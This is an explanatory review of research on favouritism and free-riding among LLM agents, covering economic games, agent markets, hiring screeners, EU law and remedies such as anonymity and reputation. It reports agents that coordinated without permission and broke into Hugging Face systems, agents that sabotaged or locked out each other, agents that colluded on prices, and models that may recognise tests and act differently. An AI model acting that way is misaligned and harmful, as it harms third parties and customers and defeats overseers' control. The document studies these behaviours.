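The study describes the link as predictive rather than causal, and one result supports this caution. Some agents were told to consider what others were thinking, which made them slightly more cooperative in the games. If cooperation improved reports, these instructions should have improved the reports too. The instructions raised completeness by 0.023 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. However, their effect in the games was small, so any benefit to the reports could easily have been too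 small to detect.

A simpler explanation for part of the link is that some weak models choose high numbers whatever the game. Several small models put in nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, took nearly the maximum from the common pool, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in collective risk, where 1 token from each of the ten players would have been enough. This habit looks greedy in the common-pool game but cooperative in the other two. If these models also withdrew too much in O-Ring and wrote poor reports, O-Ring withdrawals and report quality would be linked even if cooperation played no part. The controls for ability should remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

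The games could still be useful for screening because they are quick. One round of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single research project, and about 20 rounds were enough for a stable profile. The next step is to estimate the weights from some models and test how well they predict the reports of other models.

### What the study shows about favouritism and free-riding

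In their ethics statement, Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model that favours its own group or free-rides in games might do the same in a working team. They didn't test this. Their public goods game might seem to measure both tendencies, but it can't isolate favouritism. A token for the agent's own group becomes 2 tokens, shared among five. A token for everyone becomes 1.5, shared among ten:

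own group: 2.0 ÷ 5 = 0.40 to each member, 2.0 in total

everyone: 1.5 ÷ 10 = 0.15 to each player, 1.5 in total

An agent that gives to its group may be favouring insiders, but it may also be trying to maximise the total payoff or minimise its own loss. A multiplier of 4 for the global pool would separate these motives. Every insider, including the giver, would get 0.40 from either pool, so choosing the group pool over the global one would only deprive outsiders. One version of the published instructions also wrongly told agents that their group had eight members, when the ten players were split into two groups of five.

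In O-Ring, it isn't even clear which choice is the selfish one. The game takes its name from the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and one weak member can ruin a group's output:

group output = 1,000 × share of the pool left × the five members' withdrawals, each divided by 10 and multiplied together

Each group needs an output of at least 50 to succeed. If all ten agents each withdraw 5 units, each group produces about 23 and both fail. If they each withdraw 6, each group produces about 54 and each agent ends up with 14. If they each withdraw 10, both groups succeed, but each agent ends up with 10. The average withdrawal combines the first 6 units, which are a necessary investment, with any units beyond that, which are mostly waste.

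Agents' withdrawals reduce their own payoffs, so a free-rider would withdraw little and rely on the others. If the other nine withdraw 10 each, an agent that withdraws 1 leaves its group with an output of 54.5, still enough to succeed, and ends up with 19. On this reading, the O-Ring result would link free-riding to better reports. Kumar and colleagues treat high withdrawal as overuse of a shared resource in some places and as disengagement from the team in others, but overuse fits the rules of the game much better.

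The research projects gave agents little opportunity to free-ride. At the experiment's prices, a typical run cost about $0.15, well below the smallest budget, and the size of the budget had no clear effect on any score. Most agents could therefore spend freely without leaving later teams short. They also had no payoff of their own, so they would have gained nothing by holding back. The projects could not show favouritism between model families, because every agent in a project ran on the same model.

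A direct test would give agents their own tasks and budgets, plus a shared resource such as a set of software tests. Researchers could then check whether the models that contributed least in a public goods game also contributed least to the shared resource. For favouritism, the results would depend on which game and which work they chose. Chen's agents relied much less on group names once they could keep points for themselves, and the own-family gaps that Cassel and colleagues found varied widely across realistic tasks.

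### Experiments that models recognise

A game is a poor guide to real work if a model plays it by reproducing what its training data says about such games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection to an experiment in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word. Over many pairings, the whole population settled on one word without being told to. Barrie and Törnberg showed the instructions to 14 models and asked what they resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the word as the best move after a success. Some also predicted that everyone would end up agreeing. The agents' choices in the experiment would therefore look the same whether they were forming a convention or reproducing a known result from their training data.

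*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the original researchers, found that models assumed the game had only two players. The models recommended sticking to the first successful word, which would make it harder for a large population to agree, since different pairs start with different words. Recall of training data also doesn't explain why a small, stubborn minority could overturn a word that everyone else had adopted.

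The reply is convincing for that game because neither word is the right answer. It is much less convincing for favouritism and free-riding, because the public goods game has a textbook solution and minimal group experiments have a famous result. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that recall may also spoil results from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When they asked models about their choices in that game, most said they had relied on published research.

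*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) measures how common this problem is by auditing 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, remember what has happened and be unaware of what the experiment is testing. The instructions should influence the result as little as possible, and researchers should compare the outcome with real human data. At least 91% of the simulations broke one or more of these requirements.

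Six recent models correctly identified the purpose of a simulation from its instructions in 65% of cases, and in about 91% of cases for public goods and common-pool games. Models can therefore recognise these games when asked, but this doesn't show that they do so while playing. If they do, it is hard to predict whether the games will understate or overstate how much they share at work. An agent might keep its tokens in a game because that is the textbook solution but share readily at work, or it might share in a game because it suspects a test and be less generous when it doesn't suspect one.

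The audit also repeated five published simulations, none of them about favouritism or free-riding, with some of the missing controls added. In one about fake news, the original instructions told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents that ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, the pattern that a well-known theory predicts formed in 61% of cases when agents saw a list of friends and enemies, and in 34% when they had to work out the relationships from conversation. A simulation of growing social networks gave similar results with and without the added controls.

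Some of the requirements also matter more for imitating people than for predicting how AI teams behave. Developers often run many copies of one model, so a simulation with identical agents may be realistic. The rule about instructions is more relevant to predicting AI teams. Del Giudice and colleagues gave their agents no personas or private goals, whereas Huynh and colleagues told some of theirs to be selfish. The factions in the first study are therefore better evidence of what models do by default than the low contributions in the second.

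Plain mistakes can also produce false results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its own benchmark. When the software couldn't read a model's answer, it recorded a default choice as if the model had made it. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable to this error because they can use up their token limit before they answer. The first release also compared play with the wrong equilibrium, and an unnoticed zero in the analysis produced one of the findings.

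### Small groups and large ones

Tests on a few agents may not show what a large team will do. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using the same word-choice game, limited to two words. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history of up to five meetings. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations far larger than would have been practical if they had queried the model each time.

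A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100, and every time with 1,000. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more had the opposite preference. Testing a single agent would have missed the bias in GPT-4o groups and wrongly predicted the direction of the bias in Llama 3.1 groups of six or more.

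In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide which word the group adopts. In larger groups, luck evens out and the result depends more on how agents respond to what they have seen, so even a slight lean toward one word can decide it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Nobody knows whether favouritism or free-riding changes with group size in this way. The agents in Flint and colleagues' experiments only chose words, so they had nothing to give away, and each population used copies of one model. Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect of group size on cooperation, but their groups had three to ten members. For some pairs of words, Flint and colleagues would also have seen little effect in groups that small.

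### Agents in more realistic work

Other experiments give agents tasks closer to real work instead of games. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several, all using Claude models, by the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies what advanced models can do and how they might cause harm.

In one experiment, between 10 and 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, using a discussion forum and a shared code repository. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but got few accepted, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to separate files. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

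Every agent was working and none was shutting out a particular group, so this siloed work was neither favouritism nor free-riding. But anyone counting only the accepted changes would have thought the Opus 4.8 agents cooperated well. *Beyond Task Success*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a similar problem in a cooking game for pairs of agents. Pairs with high success rates often repeated work or left each other's requests unanswered. Results also depended strongly on which models were paired in which roles, so a model's behaviour in games with copies of itself may not predict its behaviour in a mixed team.

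The results of another Anthropic experiment resemble the withholding of information that Yadav and colleagues found. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

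This doesn't show that the agents were unwilling to share. An agent might not have realised that its private fact was important, or it might have mentioned the fact and then deferred to the majority. More capable models generally scored higher, so selfishness is an unlikely explanation. In Yadav and colleagues' game, by contrast, o3, a fairly capable model, withheld information while often writing about leverage.

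The closest parallel to the common-pool game was a job queue with limited capacity. Each agent could improve its own chances at the others' expense by submitting requests more often. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the queue. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Greed may explain this, but so may the tendency of copies of a model to choose the same solution. A habit that is harmless in one agent can overwhelm a system when all of them have it. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that whether it works would depend on their instructions and willingness to cooperate.

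Agents also fought when their tasks were incompatible. Anthropic told three copies of a model to each convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged each other's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although some came only after one agent had locked the others out.

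The agents fought despite running on the same model, though they may not have known that they were copies. Each agent followed its own instructions, and the instructions couldn't all be met. This wasn't in-group bias, since there were no groups, but in a system where agents work for different customers, the same kind of conflict could look like hostility towards outsiders.

Cooperation can be harmful too. When three to eight agents sold the same product and could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. An experimenter would score that as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a market it makes customers pay more.

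These experiments show that agents can cause trouble for each other outside games. Anthropic did not compare the results with how the same models play economic games, so we don't know whether play in such games would have predicted the trouble.

### Helping at a cost

In a 2026 incident, AI agents did the reverse of free-riding. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Around 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they found that agents had begun to risk their own chances of success to help the group.

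Some of these sacrifices were small, because the group recruited agents that were close to the end of their runs or whose results it already regarded as spoiled. One agent reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero", which made its help like giving away tokens in the public goods game that it could no longer spend. A purely selfish agent would still have had no reason to help, but such help is weaker evidence of generosity than a sacrifice by an agent with a good chance of succeeding alone.

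i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes an agent that at first questioned whether the sacrifice was worth it, and agreed after others had repeatedly encouraged it. Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations for such behaviour. Models may give in to pressure because developers train them to be agreeable, they may imitate the many human stories of self-sacrifice in their training text, or they may have learned to put a team's success first when training rewarded a shared result. The reluctant agent fits the first explanation best, but one case can't rule out the others.

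The investigation is also limited as evidence because METR and Redwood had only six days, examined a small part of the episode, and relied heavily on AI tools that sometimes missed things or got them wrong. They can't say how often agents refused to help. The agents' generosity to one another also harmed Hugging Face, which would have been better off if they had kept to themselves.

Training may determine which of these tendencies an agent shows. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI attributes part of the agents' deference to training them as subagents that take orders from an orchestrator. Anderson expects the opposite problem if developers reward each agent for how much it seems to contribute compared with its teammates. Agents could then learn to free-ride and to claim credit for others' work. If this prediction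 is right, further training could make a model's game results out of date. Affonso designed his set of 38 games so that researchers can rerun it on each new model.

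## Who bears the cost in a deployed system?

When agents favour their own group, they harm people whose agents are outsiders, as well as the applicants and sellers they pass over. When agents free-ride, someone else pays for the computing or does the missing work. Researchers have measured several of these losses, but mostly in simulations where nobody lost a job or any money. For deployed systems, we mostly have to infer them. The three recent incidents that Anderson reviews, for example, involved agents that coordinated without permission or carried out a hacking group's orders, not favouritism or free-riding.

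### A market with a common model and a rare one

In a hypothetical market, agents do both the buying and the selling. Half the sellers use agents from model family A and half use family B, and all the sellers are equally good. Among the buyers, 80% use family A. Every buyer's agent gives 60% of its orders to sellers' agents from its own family and 40% to the others.

orders to sellers using A = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

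orders to sellers using B = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%

A seller using A therefore gets about 27% more orders than an equally good seller using B. If the buyers were split equally, each family would get 50% and the gap would disappear. More generally:

gap = (2 × share of buyers using A − 1) × (2 × share of orders kept in the family − 1)

Here the gap is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points. It is zero if the buyers are evenly split or if their agents have no bias.

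The bias in this market is mild and equally strong in both model families, yet it hurts only the sellers who use the less common family, B. Buyers' agents from family B favour B sellers as much as those from family A favour A sellers, but there are too few B agents to offset the A agents' bias. An auditor who tested the two families separately would find the same bias in each and might wrongly conclude that the two cancel out.

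Sellers using B have a reason to switch to A. Suppose enough do that 80% of sellers now use A. A preference of 60 to 40 between equal groups means that a buyer's agent is 1.5 times as likely to pick an insider as an equally good outsider. If that preference stays the same, the remaining B sellers make up 20% of sellers but get 17% of orders, or about 19% fewer orders each than A sellers. They have almost as much reason to switch as before, and A's developer gains customers without having a better model.

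Stored reputations could widen the gap. Suppose the sellers are again evenly split, and buyers' agents also weight each seller by how many orders it completed the month before.

| Month | Orders to sellers using A | Orders to sellers using B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 72% | 28% |

With buyers evenly split, both families would stay at 50%. The weighting is crude, and a market operator could use average ratings instead of the number of orders. But ratings would also be skewed if agents rated their own family higher. In the first month, A sellers get 86% of their orders from their own family's agents, and B sellers get 27%. If every agent adds half a star for its own family, the average rating rises by 0.43 stars for A sellers and 0.14 for B sellers.

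All of this is calculated from an assumed bias. Opus gave more to agents labelled as Opus, but no experiment described so far had buyers' agents choose between sellers' agents of different model families. The part about reputations has slightly more support, because the trust gap in Lee's long simulations was still growing when they stopped. There is also a way to store reputations. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, as a way to check an agent's identity and past behaviour. The paper lists no protocol for deciding who gets a resource that many agents want.

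### Sellers and buyers in experimental markets

A good seller can lose orders even when agents favour no group. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), buying agents favoured whichever business made the first offer, giving it a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most widely, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring a contractor. A business whose software was slow to make offers would lose most of its trade in this market, however good its work.

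Sellers' income also depends on which model buyers use. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that agents never chose some brands of stapler, and that replacing a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release shifted a substantial share of sales between products. The preview favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the release favoured those in the top row. A seller could therefore lose income because of a model update it didn't know about. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models also differ considerably in how they weigh price, delivery time and ratings when choosing between Amazon sellers.

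These habits make family favouritism hard to detect from sales figures. If sellers using B replied more slowly or appeared lower on the page, they would lose orders even if buyers were unbiased.

A buyer or seller can also lose because their own agent is weak. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 employees, who each had a $100 budget and let Claude agents trade their real belongings. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

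The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was selling and $2.45 less when Opus was buying. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

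The employees didn't notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The goods were real, but Anthropic carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. The participants were volunteers from a single company. In an earlier simulation, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more, whereas $2.45 is about 12% of the average price in Anthropic's market. Second-hand goods may leave more room for haggling. Both results suggest that people may not know when their agents get them worse deals, though neither shows favouritism.

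### Applicants

In hiring, a screening mistake harms the applicant more than the employer. Pagan and colleagues point out that if a well-written letter gets a weaker candidate onto the shortlist, the employer will probably notice at the interview. The stronger candidate who lost the place never gets an interview and cannot learn that the choice of writing model decided the outcome.

Even when the same model wrote everyone's letters, random variation in the scores displaced about 8.2% of strong candidates. The worst mismatch between writing models added another 7.3 percentage points, which is the loss of about two in 25 described earlier. This is an average over nine screening models. With the most sensitive screeners, the worst mismatch displaced about three strong candidates in 25, so an applicant's prospects also depend on which model the employer bought.

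Pagan and colleagues argue that the burden falls on poorer applicants, who can't pay for the favoured models. But they didn't study who uses which model, and many companies offer free versions of their chatbots. Those disadvantaged may just as often be people who don't know which tool to use. Applicants who write their own letters probably do worse still, because the experiments that compared human-written and AI-written text found a preference for the latter.

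A small advantage could also change how applicants write. Xu and colleagues predict a lock-in effect, in which a popular screening model selects one style so often that other applicants adopt it. The displaced candidates are also hypothetical, since Pagan and colleagues matched real CVs to jobs that the CVs' owners had never applied for.

### Paying for waste and missing work

Free-riding on a shared budget works like the public goods game in reverse, because each member contributes by holding back. Suppose four teams share one account for their agents' computing and do similar jobs. Three careful teams use $1,000 of computing each, the fourth uses $3,000, and the account holder splits the bill equally:

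each team's bill = (3 × $1,000 + $3,000) ÷ 4 = $1,500

Each careful team pays $500 towards the fourth team's waste, and the fourth pays only half the cost of the computing it used. Equal billing also gives all four teams a reason to be careless, because a team's bill rises by only $25 when it uses an extra $100 of computing and falls by only $25 when it saves $100.

The expensive team may only have left model names visible, even if its agents are neither lazy nor greedy. In the experiments on factions, visible names raised token use by 55% on average. If that turned a $1,000 job into a $1,550 one, each of the other teams would pay about $138 extra, probably without ever finding out why.

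Billing each team for what it uses removes this subsidy but can create another. If one team spends $400 on software tests that all four rely on, it pays the full $400 instead of the $100 it would have paid under equal billing, and the other three get the tests for nothing. Neither method is fair unless the account holder can tell computing that a team used for itself from computing that helped everyone.

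As in the public goods game, the transfers matter only if the teams have different principals. Inside one company, they cancel out, and the loss is the $2,000 of waste. A provider that charges everyone the same flat fee similarly makes light users subsidize heavy ones. These sums illustrate the incentives and don't come from any company's accounts.

People who have no agent in the system can also be harmed. If a hospital had used the programs that teams of agents wrote in the sepsis experiment, the missed cases would have harmed patients. AI crawlers did actual harm when they knocked code-hosting sites offline, although the crawlers were not members of a team.

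### When is different treatment unfair?

An agent is supposed to put its principal first, so it does nothing wrong by rejecting a seller who delivers late or by bargaining for a low price. Someone with a weaker negotiating agent is like someone with a worse lawyer. They can reasonably object if they didn't know the agent was weaker or couldn't afford a better one, but the other side's agent has not mistreated them. It is harder to defend a buyer's agent that picks a seller only because the two share a model family, since that choice doesn't help the buyer and other sellers can't change it by doing better work.

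Economists distinguish two reasons for treating groups differently. Discrimination from preference, which Gary Becker analysed in the 1950s, means favouring a group for its own sake, even to one's own detriment. Statistical discrimination means using a group's average record to guess an individual's quality when better information is missing. A buyer's agent might favour family A regardless of its record, or because A's agents have made fewer mistakes.

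An individual's own record can help to tell the two apart. An agent that cares only about reliability should rely less on the family average as it learns more about the seller. One simple way to do this is to count the average as if it were ten past jobs:

estimated reliability = (10 × family average + jobs done well) ÷ (10 + jobs done)

Suppose family A's agents succeed 90% of the time and family B's 80%. If a buyer's agent has no records for individual agents, choosing A makes sense. But if a B agent has done 29 of its 30 jobs well, its estimated success rate is 37 ÷ 40, or 92.5%, and it should get the order ahead of an untested A agent. A buyer's agent that still chooses A is showing a preference. In Chen's experiments, the smallest models favoured a stingy insider over a generous outsider, which looks more like preference, while most of the others followed the individual record.

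The direction of the bias also helps show whether it reflects accurate averages. If it does, all buyers should favour the same family, whichever is more reliable. In the hypothetical market, agents from A and B each favour their own family, and they can't both be right about which is better. Both preferences could be justified if agents worked better with their own family, for example because they misunderstood each other less often. A developer could test that by comparing the results of mixed and matched pairs.

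Model family is, to some extent, a legitimate sign of reliability, since a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation in Affonso's games than its size or generation did. But a family is a broad category. The strong and weak negotiators in Anthropic's market were both Claude models, so a buyer who knew only the family could not have told them apart. Cooperation also fell sharply between versions of OpenAI's small models, so a family's average can quickly go out of date. The exact model and version is a better guide than the family, and the agent's own record is better than either.

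Judging agents by their group's average can be unfair to individuals even when the average is accurate. The principal of an excellent B agent loses orders because of mistakes that other people's agents made. If buyers avoid new B agents, those agents get fewer chances to build the records that would show which of them are good.

These are all harms to people and companies. Unfairness to the agents themselves would matter morally only if they had interests, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

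### What the law reaches

As of late 2026, the law covers few of these harms directly. EU employment law prohibits discrimination based on sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and US federal law has a similar list. Neither list includes the choice of a writing model. An applicant might still argue indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. That would require evidence that, say, older applicants more often use the models that screeners mark down. Pagan and colleagues offer no such evidence, and they doubt that the affected group corresponds closely to race, gender or nationality.

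The EU's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk, but its main requirements for them are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* names employment and education among the areas affected. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Annex III does not list agents that choose between suppliers.

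It is also unclear whether the Act's rules on bias would cover a preference for one model's prose. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias that is likely to endanger health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. A screener that marks down letters written with Llama doesn't obviously do any of these. Pagan and colleagues think the Act could be used to require audits of such preferences, but accept that current guidance doesn't mention them. If evidence linked such a preference to a protected group, the amended Article 77 would help by giving equality authorities access to documents that companies keep under the Act.

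EU law on large platforms comes closer to the idea of in-group bias. Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers, which are very large platforms that the European Commission has designated, from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. The Commission, which enforces this rule, found in July 2026 that Alphabet had broken it by favouring its own shopping, flight, hotel and other services in Google Search (*Case DMA.100193*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the fine at €460 million and notes that the finding leaves out AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries.

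For AI agents, the rule has two large gaps. First, it applies only to designated services. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 services, none of them a stand-alone AI assistant, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a gatekeeper. Second, it protects companies only from a platform that favours its own products. In the hypothetical market, the sellers using A are independent businesses that rent a model from A's developer, so favouring them would probably not count as favouring the developer's own products, even if the developer were a gatekeeper. A seller using B would have a better case if a gatekeeper sold its own selling agent and ranked it above rival agents on its marketplace.

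The first gap may narrow. In its *DMA Review*, the European Commission raises concerns about gatekeepers favouring their own AI services and promises to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, a category the law already covers. But it proposes no change to the law. Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) reports that a separate order of July 2026 requires Google to give rival AI assistants access to Android's features on equal terms with Gemini. This gives users more choice of assistant but does not affect which sellers the assistant prefers.

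On liability for an agent's choices, Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for models that transact on our behalf "simply don't exist yet". This is a fair description of rules written specifically for agents, but ordinary law still applies to the companies that use them. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as missed orders.

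A seller that loses orders to favouritism would therefore struggle to find anyone to sue. It has no contract with the buyers who passed it over, and buyers can generally choose suppliers for almost any reason. A buyer whose own agent overpaid to favour its family has a stronger complaint against the company that provided the agent, but would have to notice the loss and prove its cause. That could be difficult if agents reveal as little about their reasons as Opus did in its visible messages.

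The person who loses out often can't investigate why. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes systems by how much governance their agents share. A company that runs every agent in a team can inspect and change all of them. On a platform shared by several organisations, each controls only its own agents and relies on common rules for the rest. The open internet has no central authority, so a seller can't examine the buyers' agents that turned it down, and may have nobody to complain to.

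## What reduces favouritism and free-riding?

Hiding group labels is the best-supported remedy for favouritism, and letting agents learn each other's reputations is one of the best-supported remedies for free-riding. The two may be compatible. Agents have to recognise one another to use reputations, but they may be able to do so without knowing anyone's group. No experiment has tested this against both problems at once.

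Teams that saw no family labels formed no factions, and both a sharing bonus and an explicit protocol made o3 pass on more information. Penalties are riskier. They sometimes harmed a team more than the free-riding did, and a public reprimand restored sharing within a group but left outsiders with almost nothing.

### Hiding who said what

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote decides the result. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether agents treat an answer differently because of who gave it. The ordinary debate prompt shows an agent which answer was its own and which came from a peer, while the anonymous version lists both as opinions from unnamed agents, in random order.

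The researchers looked at cases where an agent and its peer had disagreed:

identity gap = share of cases adopting the peer's answer − share keeping its own

All the agents in a debate were copies of the same model, so neither answer was more likely to be right on average, and the gap should have been close to zero. The table shows the gap in percentage points on a set of medical questions.

| Model | Ordinary debate | Anonymous debate |
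|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 60.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 43.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama-8B | 15.1 | −15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −8.2 | −6.7 |

Most of the models deferred too much to their peers. When Qwen-32B disagreed with a peer, it took the peer's answer 80% of the time, but this fell to 51% when it couldn't tell whose answer was whose. Deference also grew in the second round of debate, so anonymity probably matters more in long discussions.

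Choi and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that anonymity eliminates the bias. Llama-8B went from leaning towards its peer to leaning just as far towards itself, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. A model may still recognise its own writing style when the identity label is removed.

Anonymity made agents better at keeping right answers. Qwen-32B became 64.3% less likely to drop a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to swap a wrong answer for a peer's right one. Yet debate accuracy barely changed. The researchers offer a proof that no gain should be expected, but it is based only on votes, not on the quality of the arguments. Accuracy may have barely changed because copies of one model seldom disagree and the majority vote was already correcting many of the mistakes.

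Hiding identity could do harm when one agent knows more than the others. To test this, the researchers gave some agents roles such as doctor or general assistant. Anonymity made other agents a third less likely to adopt the doctor's answers, down from 52% to 35%, and it had the same effect on the assistant's. But the doctor was no more accurate than the assistant, so anonymity hid no real expertise in this test.

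This experiment hid the difference between an agent and its peers, not the difference between two groups. It shows that a small change to a prompt can remove an unhelpful cue, but the evidence that hiding labels reduces favouritism comes from the studies of arbitrary groups and model families.

### Reputation and gossip

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 agents a way to track one another's reputations. After each meeting, an agent described its partner's reputation in words, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to stay in contact. It also described its own reputation and could gossip about its partner to other agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and some initially preferred their own gain.

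The agents played three games: the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which they could volunteer for an energy-saving scheme, and one in which an agent could break its promise to an investor. The table shows how often they cooperated by the end.

| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
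| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation accounted for nearly all of the increase, and adding gossip raised cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Some of the effect may have come from the prompts. Agents with the reputation system had to describe their own reputation after every meeting, which regularly reminded them to behave well, and agents without the system got no comparable reminder.

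Agents with poor reputations lost their contacts and ended up isolated. This protects the others from exploitation, but it would be hard on an agent that got a bad reputation by mistake, because an agent with no partners can't show that it has improved. About 90% of the gossip was positive, which makes slander less likely but also means agents rarely received warnings.

Gossip should matter more when agents never meet the same partner twice. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested eight models in such a game. One agent, the donor, could give up c points to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit, b. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones. In the next round, each agent switched roles and got a new partner.

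An agent that gives now can expect to receive b in the next round, as long as it keeps its good name. If it values a point in the next round at a fraction γ of a point today, giving is worthwhile when:

γ × b ≥ c

Without public messages, new partners can't know who was generous, so giving brings no return, and six of the eight models never gave. When agents could gossip through public messages, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Cooperation by o4-mini rose from 0% to 98%.

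Reputation mostly failed as a remedy with reasoning models when the agents knew which round would be the last. A good reputation is no use after the last round, so a self-interested agent stops giving in that round. It then has no reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first. Reputation is therefore better suited to agents that expect to keep working in the same market than to a team assembled for a single job.

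Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that never gave, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the pair, because they compared the messages with their own experience. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents shared a convention for what the numbers meant. The researchers warn that a real system could still shut someone out unfairly or amplify existing biases.

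Neither experiment divided the agents into groups. If agents describe members of their own group more kindly than outsiders, a reputation system would record that favouritism as if it were merit.

### Leaders, norms and contracts

A group can also agree on rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studied agents sharing a resource that regrew after each harvest but collapsed if they took too much. In the version with elections, four candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive each proposed a policy, and the other agents voted. The winning policy wasn't binding, and every agent still chose its harvest in private. Only the leader saw how much each agent had taken.

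The table shows results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents that were told to be truthful. A "prosocial" leader aims for a good result for the whole group.

| Leader | Total harvest | Cycles survived (of 6) | Equality (1 = equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Appointed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
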